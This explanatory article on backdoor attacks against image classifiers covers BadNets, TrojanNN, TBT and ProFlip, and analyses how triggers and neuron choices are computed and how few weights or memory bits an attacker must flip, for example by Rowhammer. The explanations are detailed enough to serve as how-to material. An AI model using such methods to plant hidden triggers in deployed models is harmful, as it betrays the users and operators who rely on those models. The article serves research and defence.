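# Trojans engineered into a few neurons, weights or bits of a trained image classifier

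## Background: what a backdoor is and what counts as a unit

A backdoor (or trojan) is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. For an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square in one corner of the picture, and the chosen output is a label, called the target class. A well-known early example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a street-sign recogniser that misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

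Gu and colleagues created their backdoor by training the network on doctored data. Other attackers have since added backdoors to already trained networks by changing a few neurons, a few dozen bits, or a single bit. These counts mostly don't measure the same thing, and understanding why requires some knowledge of what is inside the network.

### From an image to a label

Gu and colleagues also attacked a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits and is simple enough to follow from end to end. It is a convolutional network, meaning its early layers slide small grids of weights across the image.

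The input is a grid of 28 × 28 brightness values. The first layer has 16 filters, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights. At every position, the filter multiplies the 25 pixels under it by its 25 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero. Each filter produces a 24 × 24 map called a channel. Each number in the map is the activation (the output value) of one neuron, and all 576 neurons in a channel share the same 25 weights.

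Next the network averages each 2 × 2 block, which shrinks every channel to 12 × 12. The second layer has 32 filters, and each of these looks at all 16 channels at once, so it has 16 × 25 = 400 weights. Out come 32 channels of 8 × 8, which another round of averaging reduces to 4 × 4. That leaves 512 numbers. They feed the feature layer, 512 neurons whose activations summarise the image, and the feature layer feeds the classification layer, which computes one score, or logit, for each of the ten digits:

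$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{512} w_{c,j}\, a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature neuron $j$, $w_{c,j}$ is the weight from that neuron to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias. The network outputs the digit with the highest logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The unattacked network gets 99.5% of digits right.

The logit is a sum of products $w_{c,j}a_j$, so one product can outweigh the other 511 if its weight or activation is large enough. Several of the attacks that alter very few neurons, weights or bits depend on this. Larger classifiers end in much the same way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes both convolutional networks and vision transformers as an encoder that turns the image into a feature vector, followed by one or more layers that turn the vector into logits.

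### Two requirements, one objective

A backdoored network must assign triggered images to the target class and still classify clean images about as well as before. Researchers measure the first with the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class, and the second with clean accuracy, its accuracy on images without the trigger.

Either requirement is trivial alone. A digit reader that answers "7" to everything has an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10%. An untouched network has excellent clean accuracy and no backdoor. The difficulty lies in the combination, which Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, write as a single minimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation:

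$$\min_{\hat\theta,\,\tau}\; L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta) + \gamma\, L_{\text{trigger}}(\hat\theta,\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\theta,\hat\theta)\le k$$

The original weights are $\theta$, the altered weights $\hat\theta$ and the trigger $\tau$. The first loss is small when the network gives clean images their true labels, and the second when it gives triggered images the target label. $\gamma$ sets the importance of the second loss relative to the first. The last part limits the altered network to at most $k$ differences from the original, which Bai and colleagues count in bits.

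Nearly the whole field uses the two losses. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) gives the same sum, with equal weights, for attacks through training data, which have no cap. The cap is needed to show how little of a network has to change for an attack to work.

Leaving out the clean-accuracy term changes the problem a great deal. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier attacks that ruin a network's accuracy by changing only one bit, and a third that changes one bit to get a single chosen image misclassified. Neither kind of attack is a backdoor, because a backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger without changing how the network classifies other images.

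If every test image is counted, a network unaffected by the trigger will still have a success rate of about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this by counting only images whose true label differs from the target.

### Three times at which a backdoor can enter

The best-known way to insert a backdoor is to add images that contain the trigger and have the wrong label to the training data. A network trained on this data, called a poisoned model, learns the backdoor along with its proper task.

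But neither of the two requirements involves training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) made this point in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and inserted backdoors by editing the weights of trained networks directly. Such an attacker supplies the model to the victim, for instance through a public repository, and needs a few sample images rather than the original training set.

The third opportunity comes while the model is running. The attacker alters the copy of the weights in the computer's memory and leaves the file on disk unchanged. Most of this work assumes a memory-chip defect called Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a chip flips bits in physically neighbouring rows (Mutlu and Kim, 2019, *RowHammer*). Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the same fault in the memory of a graphics processor, the kind of chip on which many models run.

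How well we can count the units an attacker changed depends on when the attack happens. Training on poisoned data can move all of the weights, and the victim has no clean copy of the model to compare against, so there is hardly an answer to how many units the attacker changed. Finding out whether a poisoned model's backdoor is concentrated takes a different kind of experiment. When the attacker edits a finished model, comparing the two files gives an exact count, but extra edits take almost no effort, so the attacker has little reason to make only a few. When the attacker flips bits in memory, each additional bit is difficult. Li and colleagues explain that the cells that can flip are sparse, and that it is hard to find several that line up with the bits an attacker wants. The smallest counts therefore come from attacks on memory, which probably reflects the attackers' incentives as much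 as anything about networks.

### How a network stores a weight

What one flipped bit does to a weight depends on the number format.

A quantized model stores each weight as a small integer, usually of 8 bits, and multiplies it by a step size $\Delta$ that many weights share. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, set the step for each layer so that the layer's largest weight becomes 127. In the usual encoding the top bit counts negatively:

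$$w = \Delta\,(-128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0)$$

With a step of 0.01, the weight 0.75 is stored as the integer 75, or 01001011 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.74, flipping the bit worth 64 gives 0.11, and flipping the top bit gives −0.53. No single flip can move the weight by more than 128 steps, which is roughly the size of the largest weight in the layer. Most flips have no noticeable effect. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026), a random flip among the quantized weights of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, lowered accuracy by a median of zero points. However, quantized models usually keep their biases in a 32-bit format, where one flip can have a far larger effect.

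A full-precision model stores every weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction, the mantissa:

$$v = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent}-127} \times (1+\text{mantissa})$$

The number 0.75 is $2^{-1} \times 1.5$, so its exponent field holds 126 (binary 01111110) and its mantissa is 0.5. Li and colleagues use it to show how unequal the 32 bits are:

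| Bit that flips | What changes in the formula | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | plus becomes minus | −0.75 |
| Second bit of the mantissa | mantissa goes from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | exponent goes from 126 to 127 | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | exponent goes from 126 to 254 | about 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

The number of flipped bits measures how much memory changed, but it is a poor measure of how much the network changed. Flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight multiplies or divides the weight by 2 for the lowest bit and by $2^{128}$ for the highest. By contrast, flipping all eight bits of an 8-bit integer weight can move it by at most 255 steps, about twice the largest weight in its layer. The most extreme floating-point changes are no use for a backdoor, however, because a weight of 10³⁸ overwhelms everything else in the network and clean accuracy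 collapses.

### What a count proves

Suppose an attack changes $k$ units of a network and meets both requirements, for example with a success rate above 90% and a loss of less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Then $k^* \le k$, where $k^*$ is the smallest number of changed units that would have been enough in that network.

Showing that fewer changes would fail is much harder, because it means ruling out every smaller set of changes with every trigger the attacker might use. The small digit reader has about 280,000 weights, or 2.2 million bits if each weight takes 8, so there are 2.2 million single flips and about 2.5 trillion pairs to rule out. Each candidate needs its own search for a trigger, and a bad optimiser can miss a trigger that exists.

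The published bounds on the number of bits an attack needs have fallen as searches improved. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, the first memory-based attack, TBT, needs around a hundred bits, and two successors, ProFlip and the attack of Bai and colleagues, need around ten. All three worked on quantized networks, which are not thought to have become more fragile in between. Two later attacks need a single bit. OneFlip, by Li and colleagues, works on full-precision models, and SOLEFLIP, from *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, works on quantized ones.

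A bound of one changed bit can only be improved to zero, and attacks that change no bits exist. Gu and colleagues mention universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an unmodified network misclassify many different images. If an attacker can optimise the trigger, some of its effect may not depend on the changed bit. One can check this by applying the same trigger to the unmodified network and counting how many images it assigns to the target class.

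The count doesn't include the trigger, so it is easy to forget that the attacker is free to design it. Li and colleagues pick the bit first and then compute a trigger to suit it. Bai and colleagues adjust the brightness and position of pixels across the whole image. Much of the attack can depend on those pixels, so an attacker who had to use a particular sticker would face a harder problem and might need more changes. The bound also doesn't apply to other backdoors. Finding one weight among millions that works shows that the network contains such a weight, but a backdoor that the same network had learned from poisoned data could still be spread over thousands of weights.

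The unit may be a neuron, a channel, a weight or a bit. In the second layer of the digit reader, one channel has 64 neurons. Its filter has 400 weights, which take up 3,200 bits in 8-bit form and 12,800 in full precision. Replacing one channel and flipping one bit both count as changing one unit.

Even with the unit fixed, a count can cover at least three things: the units the attacker changes, the units the trigger is built to drive, and the units the signal passes through. For example, an attacker might raise one weight in the digit reader's classification layer, the weight from feature neuron 40 to the digit 7, and design a 4 × 4 trigger for the bottom right corner of the image that makes neuron 40 fire strongly. The attacker has changed one weight, and the trigger is built to drive one neuron, whose own incoming weights are untouched. But on its way from the corner of the image to neuron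 40, the signal can pass through as many as 256 neurons in the first layer and 128 in the second, spread over all 48 channels.

Published attacks differ in how the units they change relate to the units that carry the trigger's signal. Rakin and colleagues report the weights they changed and the bits they flipped separately, and they select the neurons that the trigger should drive in a separate step. Hong and colleagues edit neurons in successive layers to build a path from the trigger to the output, so the units they change also carry the signal. In an attack on the classification layer alone, most of the path consists of unmodified parts of the network. Comparing the weights before and after would reveal the changed weight but not the path. Finding the path requires silencing neurons or channels and checking whether the attack success rate falls.

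## TrojanNN: a trigger built to excite one chosen neuron

Backdoors built on a single neuron go back at least to 2017, when Liu, Ma and colleagues described the attack that later papers call TrojanNN in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They wanted to put a backdoor into a model that someone else had trained and published, without seeing any of the training data. They looked inside the trained network for a neuron that is easy to excite, computed a trigger that excites it, and retrained the later layers to treat activity in this neuron as strong evidence for the target class. In the attack of Gu and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker picks the trigger first and training finds some way for the network to recognise it.

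They tried this on five models and closely studied one of them, VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people. It has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, FC6, FC7 and FC8, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron of the layer before. FC7 is the feature layer, and FC8 is the classification layer, with one logit per person. The face models that Liu and colleagues released with their code have triggers built for neuron 81 of FC6, two layers before the output.

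### Choosing the neuron and computing the trigger

The attacker first chooses a region of the image, such as a square in one corner. This fixes the trigger's shape and position but not its colours.

Next comes the neuron. Liu and colleagues found that some neurons stay low whatever one does to the pixels, and that these neurons tend to have small weights to and from the neighbouring layers. So they pick the neuron with the largest total of incoming weights, ignoring signs:

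$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

Here $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the preceding layer to the candidate neuron $t$. The rule is crude because it considers only one layer of connections. Liu and colleagues concede that a neuron's connectivity could depend on several layers, but say one was good enough in practice. The formula includes neither the trigger region nor the target class, so it gives the same neuron whatever they are. Liu and colleagues selected neuron 81 for three differently shaped regions, and the three triggers drove its activation to 107, 95 and 129.

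The colours come from gradient descent on the pixels. Let $f_t(x)$ be the activation of the chosen neuron on image $x$, and $v$ the value the attacker would like it to have. The cost is the squared shortfall, and each step moves the pixels a little way downhill:

$$C(x) = \big(v - f_t(x)\big)^2, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\big(M \circ \nabla_x C\big)$$

$\eta$ is the step size, $M$ is a mask that is 1 at pixels inside the region and 0 outside, and $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The image starts with random values inside the region and zeros outside, which the mask keeps at zero. The loop stops when the neuron's value is close enough to $v$ or the attacker gives up. The value doesn't have to reach $v$ for the attack to work. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the target is 100 and the neuron's value rises only from 0.1 to 10, which is enough.

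Up to this point the network is untouched. The attacker has only found a pattern to which it already responds strongly.

The next layer multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and adds up the results, so a small weight change has a large effect when the output is large. If a neuron outputs $a$ and the attacker changes one of its outgoing weights by $\delta$, the input of the receiving neuron shifts by $\delta a$. With $a = 107$, a change of only 0.01 shifts it by 1.07. When the neuron outputs 0, the same change has no effect. An attacker who can push a neuron far above its usual range can therefore meet both requirements of a backdoor with modest weight changes, provided that the neuron's output stays near zero on ordinary images. It is unclear how close to zero neuron 81 stays on ordinary faces, because Liu and colleagues give its value for only one starting image (zero) and no distribution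 over real photographs.

### Retraining without the training data

The attacker next needs images to retrain the later layers so that the excited neuron leads to the target class. Liu and colleagues first tried stamping the trigger on public photographs of strangers, people outside the model's original training data, from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They used a training method that keeps the weights close to their old values, so that the model would still recognize the people it was originally trained on. The resulting model assigned 99% of triggered images of strangers to the target class, but only 36% of triggered images of the original people. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to weight changes too small to outweigh what the network had learned about the original people.

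So they reconstructed a substitute training set from the model itself. For each of the 2,622 people, they started from an average face and adjusted all of its pixels by gradient descent until the network was almost certain that it was looking at that person. Images made this way are full of sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which the network could mistake for features during retraining. To prevent this, a smoothing step replaces the image $x$ with the image $y$ that minimises

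$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda V(y)$$

where $V$ adds up the differences between adjacent pixels and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothing to apply. In one comparison, smoothing raised the clean accuracy of the attacked model from 69.7% to 71.4% and hardly affected the attack success rate (98.9% without it, 98.5% with it). The finished images mostly look nothing like the people they stand for.

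Each reconstructed image then enters the new training set twice, once unmodified with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. Training starts from the published weights and changes only the layers after the chosen neuron. The unmodified copies preserve clean accuracy and the copies with the trigger create the backdoor, as in the two-part objective from the background section. According to Liu and colleagues, the training strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target class and weakens other connections into that class, because otherwise the network would predict it too often on clean images.

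On a laptop without a graphics processor, computing the face trigger took about 13 minutes and retraining took 218 minutes. Reconstructing the 2,622 faces took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days.

### How much the choice of neuron matters

Liu and colleagues measured success on triggered photographs of people VGG-Face was trained to recognise and of strangers from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They compared neuron 81 with a randomly chosen neuron in the same layer, and an internal neuron with the output neuron of the target class.

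| Trigger built to excite | Activation reached | Clean accuracy | Success, known people | Success, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 81, chosen by the rule | 107.06 | 71.7% | 91.6% | 100% |
| A random neuron | 0 | 57.3% | 47.4% | 99.7% |
| An internal neuron | 107.06 | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The output neuron | 0.987 | 78.0% | 18.7% | 39.7% |

The trigger settings evidently differed between the two comparisons, so the first row is comparable only with the second, and the third only with the fourth. Clean accuracy before any attack was about 78%.

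The results for strangers are nearly useless for judging the attack. The unmodified network has no right answer for a stranger and gives low confidence to whatever name it picks (0.33 and 0.05 for two celebrities in a demonstration), so the target class needs little confidence to outrank that name. The photographs of known people are the real test. On these, the selected neuron gave a success rate 44 percentage points higher than the random neuron did, and clean accuracy 14 points higher. But only one random neuron was tested, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a typical neuron would have done.

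In the second row, gradient descent never moved the random neuron off zero, yet the attack still succeeded on almost half of the known people. Since that neuron didn't respond to the trigger, retraining must have tied the target class to other neurons that did. Retraining alone can therefore install much of a backdoor without a neuron chosen in advance, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. Using the selected neuron provides the rest of the success rate and does less damage to clean accuracy.

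The attack fails if the trigger is built to excite the output neuron directly, even though this would be simpler. No layers come after the output, so there is nothing to retrain, and the model stays exactly as its publisher released it. Optimisation raised the output neuron to 0.987, close to complete certainty, on an image containing only the trigger. When the image also contained a real face, the model mostly classified it by the face.

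The 18.7% therefore measures what a trigger can do without any change to the weights. It is far above chance, which would give about 0.04% with 2,622 classes. It is also probably an underestimate, because Liu and colleagues computed the trigger against a blank background, and an attacker who optimised it across many faces would presumably do better.

### One neuron, two neurons or the whole layer

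A trigger can also target several neurons together. The loss is then the sum of their squared shortfalls, and the same pixels must excite all of them. Liu and colleagues compared triggers for one neuron, for two, and for every neuron in the layer. Their 2018 conference paper gives the results for the face model and for a speech model that recognises spoken digits from spectrograms. A 2017 technical report with the same title, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, also covers a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph and one that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

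| Model | Neurons in the model | Success with 1 / 2 / all | Clean accuracy with 1 / 2 / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15.2 million | 86.8% / 81.3% / 53.4% | 71.7% / 71.5% / 62.2% |
| Speech | 5.0 million | 100% / 100% / 100% | 97.0% / 97.0% / 96.8% |
| Age | 1.0 million | 98.4% / 98.0% / 86.1% | 53.0% / 49.1% / 45.0% |
| Sentences | 19,502 | 76.6% / 71.7% / 61.5% | 75.8% / 75.7% / 75.1% |

(The one-neuron face result is lower here than the 91.6% in the first comparison, with the same clean accuracy of 71.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

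In three of the four models, targeting more neurons weakened the attack. Liu and colleagues attribute this to neurons that are hard to excite. A trigger for the whole layer has to target them too, so part of the optimisation goes towards neurons whose activations barely change. Conflicts between neurons are probably a second cause. Two neurons may respond most strongly to different colours in the same pixel, and a compromise excites each of them less than a trigger built for it alone would.

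Speech is the exception. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the speech model being much smaller than the face model and to most of its neurons being easy to excite. Results in their own technical report contradict the explanation based on size. The age model has a fifth as many neurons as the speech model and the sentence model fewer than a two-hundredth as many, yet both got worse when the trigger aimed at all neurons. The explanation based on easily excited neurons may well be right, but it remains a guess because they don't report what share of neurons is easy to excite in any of the models. Another possibility is that digits are an easy case. A success rate of 100% with one neuron leaves no room to see an improvement, and a trigger that is much stronger than it needs to be could lose a good deal of strength before the success rate fell.

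The sentence task has only two classes, so an ineffective trigger may already score about 50%. If so, 61.5% is close to no attack, and even 76.6% is weak. The triggers in this comparison were three words long, and a five-word trigger raised success to 90.8%.

In the face model, the trigger's properties also matter at least as much as the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues varied the trigger's transparency, apparently with one target neuron throughout, since the result at 30% transparency is identical to the one-neuron result in the table. An opaque trigger succeeded on 98.8% of known people. Success fell to 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 72%. A trigger covering 4% of the image gave 71.5% success and cut clean accuracy to 55.2%, whereas one covering 10% gave 100% success and did not measurably reduce clean accuracy.

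The trigger's shape also mattered. A square reached 86.8% and a region in the shape of the Apple logo 95.5%, but a watermark stretched over the whole picture reached only 59.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the pooling layers of VGG-Face, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch of a channel. A compact trigger dominates the patches it covers, while a thin watermark shares every patch it crosses with the face, whose values may be larger.

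Triggers built to excite one neuron therefore range from 36% to 100% success in the same network, depending on the setting. The best setting, an opaque square covering a tenth of the picture, comfortably meets both requirements for a backdoor. The setting used to compare one, two and all neurons does not, because it lowers clean accuracy by more than six percentage points.

The chosen layer should be neither too early nor too late in the network. A neuron in an early convolutional layer responds to only a small patch of the image, so most of the trigger can't affect it. Choosing an earlier layer also makes retraining slower, since more of the network has to change. A neuron near the output can respond to the whole image but leaves few layers to retrain, and those few have to learn the backdoor without disturbing the normal classes. Liu and colleagues tried layers from the fourth convolutional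 block up to FC7 and got the best results in between. For the released face triggers they used FC6, which is past the middle of the network, after all 13 convolutional layers.

### Starting from a given logo

An attacker might prefer to choose the trigger, such as a company logo that wouldn't look odd in a photograph. Liu and colleagues tried this before they settled on computed triggers. They assumed that the attacker had part of the training data. They stamped an arbitrary logo on those images and ran each image through the network with and without it. They linked a neuron to the logo if its activation differed by more than a threshold on most of the images. They then increased the weights from these neurons to the target class in the last layer.

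It didn't work. Clean accuracy was 65% and the attack success rate was 64%. Liu and colleagues write that many neurons responded to the logo but none strongly, and that often no neurons were much more relevant to it than others. This is a problem because, by the earlier arithmetic, if the logo changes each of a thousand neurons by a small amount, the attacker has to raise a thousand weights by a lot to get a large logit, and all of those neurons also respond to ordinary faces.

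This finding applies to a network that has never seen the logo. It fits the idea that an arbitrary pattern has no dedicated neuron, and that an attacker has to construct a trigger to excite one neuron strongly. But the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues don't report how many neurons passed the threshold or how the responses were distributed, and they raised the weights directly instead of optimising them, so part of the failure could be due to the method. Gu and colleagues succeeded with an arbitrary yellow square when they could train the network to respond to it. Testing whether such training concentrates the response in a few neurons requires experiments on poisoned models.

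### Does one neuron suffice?

In the computed-trigger attack, the attacker aims the trigger at one neuron, but retraining can change any weight in the later layers. In the standard dimensions of this architecture, FC6 and FC7 have 4,096 neurons each, so the two layers after neuron 81 contain 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 2,622 weights, or about 27.5 million. Neuron 81 alone has 4,096 outgoing connections. Liu and colleagues didn't count how many weights changed.

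Rakin and colleagues counted the changed weights when they rebuilt TrojanNN as a baseline for their own attack. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The rebuilt attack changed 5,120 weights, lowered clean accuracy from 91.42% to 88.16% and had a success rate of 93.71%. Versions of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 often end in a feature layer of 512 neurons, and connecting those to ten classes takes 5,120 weights, so the retraining most likely altered the entire classification layer. The rebuilt attack differed from the original in using real test images instead of reconstructed ones, and in matching its number of target neurons to Rakin and colleagues' own attack, which aims at more than one.

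Even if all the weights changed, the backdoor could still depend on neuron 81 alone. Silencing that neuron would show whether it does, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so. The closest experiment is in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), where Wang, Yao and colleagues present a method for finding and removing backdoors. They tested it on two of the released face models, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark.

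Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in FC7, the second-to-last layer and the one after the layer containing neuron 81, by how much their activations rose when a trigger was present. In the model with the square trigger, the top 1%, about 41 neurons, had an average activation of 2.14 on clean images and 17.11 on triggered ones. So by FC7, the signal from the trigger is in dozens of neurons. They also report that, across the models they studied, the backdoor still works with the other 99% of this layer set to zero.

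Wang and colleagues silenced the highest-ranked 30% of FC7, roughly 1,200 neurons, and the original square trigger still succeeded on 87.3% of images. However, the pruning may have missed some of the neurons that mattered most for that trigger. A defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons with a substitute computed from the model, which excites a partly different set of neurons. The substitute's own success rate fell to 10.1% after the pruning. The result therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor can work without the small group of neurons that seemed enough to carry it.

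The substitute trigger that Wang and colleagues found sets off the same backdoor as the original square, although it looks different and lies elsewhere in the image. It amounts to about 311 fully replaced pixels, while the original covers 3,481. Wang and colleagues conclude that tying a trigger to specific neurons inevitably has side effects on others, which makes the backdoor respond to a wider range of patterns than the attacker intended. The substitute's success is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that activates only when neuron 81 reaches 107, unless the substitute also excites neuron 81. They don't report checking whether it does.

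One result does suggest that the backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons. Wang and colleagues trained the released models for one pass over a trigger-free tenth of the original training data. The attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 10.91% for the square and from 97.6% to zero for the watermark, but the same training left it above 93% in four models that had learned backdoors from poisoned data. They suggest that resetting a few key neurons is enough to disable TrojanNN. That is a reasonable reading, but the backdoor could be fragile for other reasons. Liu and colleagues had retrained only the last layers, on synthetic faces, which lowered clean accuracy by several points. Training on real photographs would pull those layers back towards their old weights however many neurons the backdoor used. Wang and colleagues' training raised clean accuracy in the square-trigger model from 70.8%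 to 79.5%, so the layers clearly moved a long way.

A transfer experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that the backdoor is more than a link from one neuron to one class. They took an age model with a backdoor aimed at its third convolutional layer, replaced the final classification layer, and trained the new layer to recognise gender. Although the target class no longer existed, the trigger reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 56.0%, compared with a drop from 76.7% to 74.8% in a model without the backdoor. The layers between the attacked neuron and the output had evidently kept some of the changes from the backdoor retraining, and these changes affected the new classifier even though it had not been trained on the trigger.

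Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can do well by targeting one neuron, usually better than by targeting many. They didn't limit how many weights the attack could change. An attacker who has to flip each bit in memory can't rewrite whole layers, and later memory attacks kept the computed trigger but flipped a small set of chosen bits instead of retraining.

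## TBT and ProFlip: from dozens of flipped bits to about a dozen

TrojanNN's retraining step changes far more of a network than an attacker could realistically change in memory. Bai and colleagues rebuilt TrojanNN as a baseline for their own attack and found that retraining changed 19,215 bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, it changed 155,550. TBT, which Rakin and colleagues presented in 2020, reduced the number of changed bits to several hundred, or to 84 for an attacker willing to lose a lot of clean accuracy. A year later, ProFlip reduced it to about a dozen.

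*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* showed in 2025 that a single flip is enough, including on quantized networks like the ones TBT and ProFlip attack. The older attacks remain useful because their papers report how the number of flips changes with the success rate, the trigger and the network. All of these attacks assume an attacker who knows every weight and can flip any chosen bit, which real memory rarely allows.

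### TBT: retraining a handful of weights

Rakin and colleagues plan the whole attack on a copy of the model before flipping any bits in the one in memory. For CIFAR-10 they use 128 test images and no training data.

They begin by choosing neurons in the feature layer. TrojanNN's rule for choosing a neuron ignores the target class, but TBT's depends on it. The attacker runs the sample images through the network, computes the loss $L$, and finds its gradient with respect to each weight that leads into the logit of the target class $t$. The neurons whose weights have the largest gradients, ignoring signs, are the ones to use. Rakin and colleagues call this Neural Gradient Ranking. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient works out to

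$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{t,j}} = \sum_i \big(p_t(x_i) - y_i\big)\, a_j(x_i)$$

where $p_t(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives the target class on image $x_i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the image really belongs to that class and 0 if not, and $a_j(x_i)$ is the activation of neuron $j$. So a neuron tends to rank high if it is very active on images where the network gives the target class too much or too little probability. An accurate network has few such images, and a handful of the 128 may settle most of the ranking.

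After choosing the neurons, TBT designs a trigger much as TrojanNN does. The trigger is a square patch in the bottom right corner, usually 10 × 10 pixels on a 32 × 32 image. Gradient descent adjusts the patch's colours, on an otherwise blank image, to bring the activation of every chosen neuron as close as possible to 10.

The attacker then trains only the weights that connect the chosen neurons to the target class, one per neuron, and freezes the rest of the network. This replaces retraining. Ordinary training adjusts these few weights to lower the sum of the usual two losses, one on clean images and one on triggered images. The attacker then compares the new 8-bit integers with the old ones to find which bits to flip.

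This last step, which Rakin and colleagues call Trojan Bit Search, looks for good weight values without considering how many bit flips they take. In their results, each changed weight takes an average of 3.5 to 4.4 flips, close to the average of four for replacing an 8-bit number with a random one. A small change can also take more flips than a large one. Moving a weight from 63 to 64 (00111111 to 01000000) flips seven bits, while moving it from 0 to 64 flips only one. The problem is worse with 32-bit weights, where Li and colleagues needed about 2,050 flips to run TBT on a full-precision ResNet-18.

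The main result is for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Flipping 84 of the network's 88 million weight bits, spread over 24 weights, made it assign 91.93% of images with the trigger to the target class. But its accuracy on clean images fell from about 91.9% to 82.28%, more than doubling its error rate.

Comparing the 84 flips with all 88 million bits is also misleading, because TBT selects only from the weights leading into one logit. ResNet-18 has 512 of these, one per feature neuron, for a total of 4,096 bits. The 84 flips alter about 2% of those bits.

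TBT worked much better for some target classes than for others. With 150 weights, class 1 reached 98.96% success and 91.68% clean accuracy, while class 6 reached only 80.82% and 80.89%. Moving the patch to the top left corner raised class 6 to 96.41% success and 87.91% clean accuracy. Rakin and colleagues suspect that the important features of different classes lie in different parts of the image.

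### ProFlip: one weight at a time

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, kept the three stages of TBT and changed how each one works.

ProFlip chooses feature neurons by adapting a method for finding which pixels to alter to fool a classifier. It starts with the feature-layer activations for a clean image and finds the two neurons whose increase would most favour the target class over the others. It raises both by 0.1 and repeats until the classification layer outputs the target class or the total change hits a limit. It does this for every sample image and keeps the neurons selected every time. In ResNet-18, that left 30 of the 512 feature neurons for CIFAR-10 and 36 for ImageNet.

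Chen and colleagues checked their choice of neurons by setting them to 10 and all the others to random values within their normal range. The network then chose the target class every time. They apparently did this before flipping any bits. If so, the original weights already tie those 30 neurons to the target class strongly enough to determine the output. But no small patch of pixels will drive all 30 to 10 on every image, so the attacker flips bits to make up for the shortfall.

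ProFlip's trigger is better suited to real photographs than TBT's. Chen and colleagues optimise the patch on clean images rather than on a blank background, and they also train it to make the whole network output the target class. On an unmodified ResNet-18, the patch had a success rate of 50.96% on CIFAR-10 and 44.22% on ImageNet, where chance would be 10% and 0.1%.

The bit search is greedy. It gives each parameter $\theta_i$ (a weight or a bias) a score that estimates how much the loss on triggered images would fall if the parameter rose as far as it can:

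$$F_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\,(\theta_{\max} - \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude in the same group of parameters, such as all the weights of one layer. Keeping modified parameters below it leaves the layer's quantization step unchanged. A parameter scores zero if the attack would need to decrease it, because earlier work had found that increasing parameters to large values is more effective.

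The search changes parameters only in the group containing the highest score. It tries 20 evenly spaced values for the highest-scoring parameter in that group and keeps the value with the lowest combined loss on clean and triggered images. If the success rate is still below 94%, it recalculates the scores and changes another parameter, up to a limit of 100 flips.

On CIFAR-10, the search stopped after changing two weights, with five bit flips in one and seven in the other. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. On ImageNet, the search changed three weights with 15 flips. The attack succeeded 94.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 69% to 67.6%.

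As in TBT, the number of flipped bits is a by-product, because ProFlip tries to change few parameters but picks their new values regardless of how many flips they require. With 128 sample images instead of 256, it again changed two weights, but with seven flips in total. The attack succeeded 96.3% of the time, and clean accuracy was 88.4%.

The target class matters for ProFlip too. For class 6, it needed only one weight and four bit flips, with 96.9% success and 92.21% clean accuracy. Class 6 was the hardest target for TBT, so the difficulty probably came from TBT or the particular network Rakin and colleagues trained, not from the class itself.

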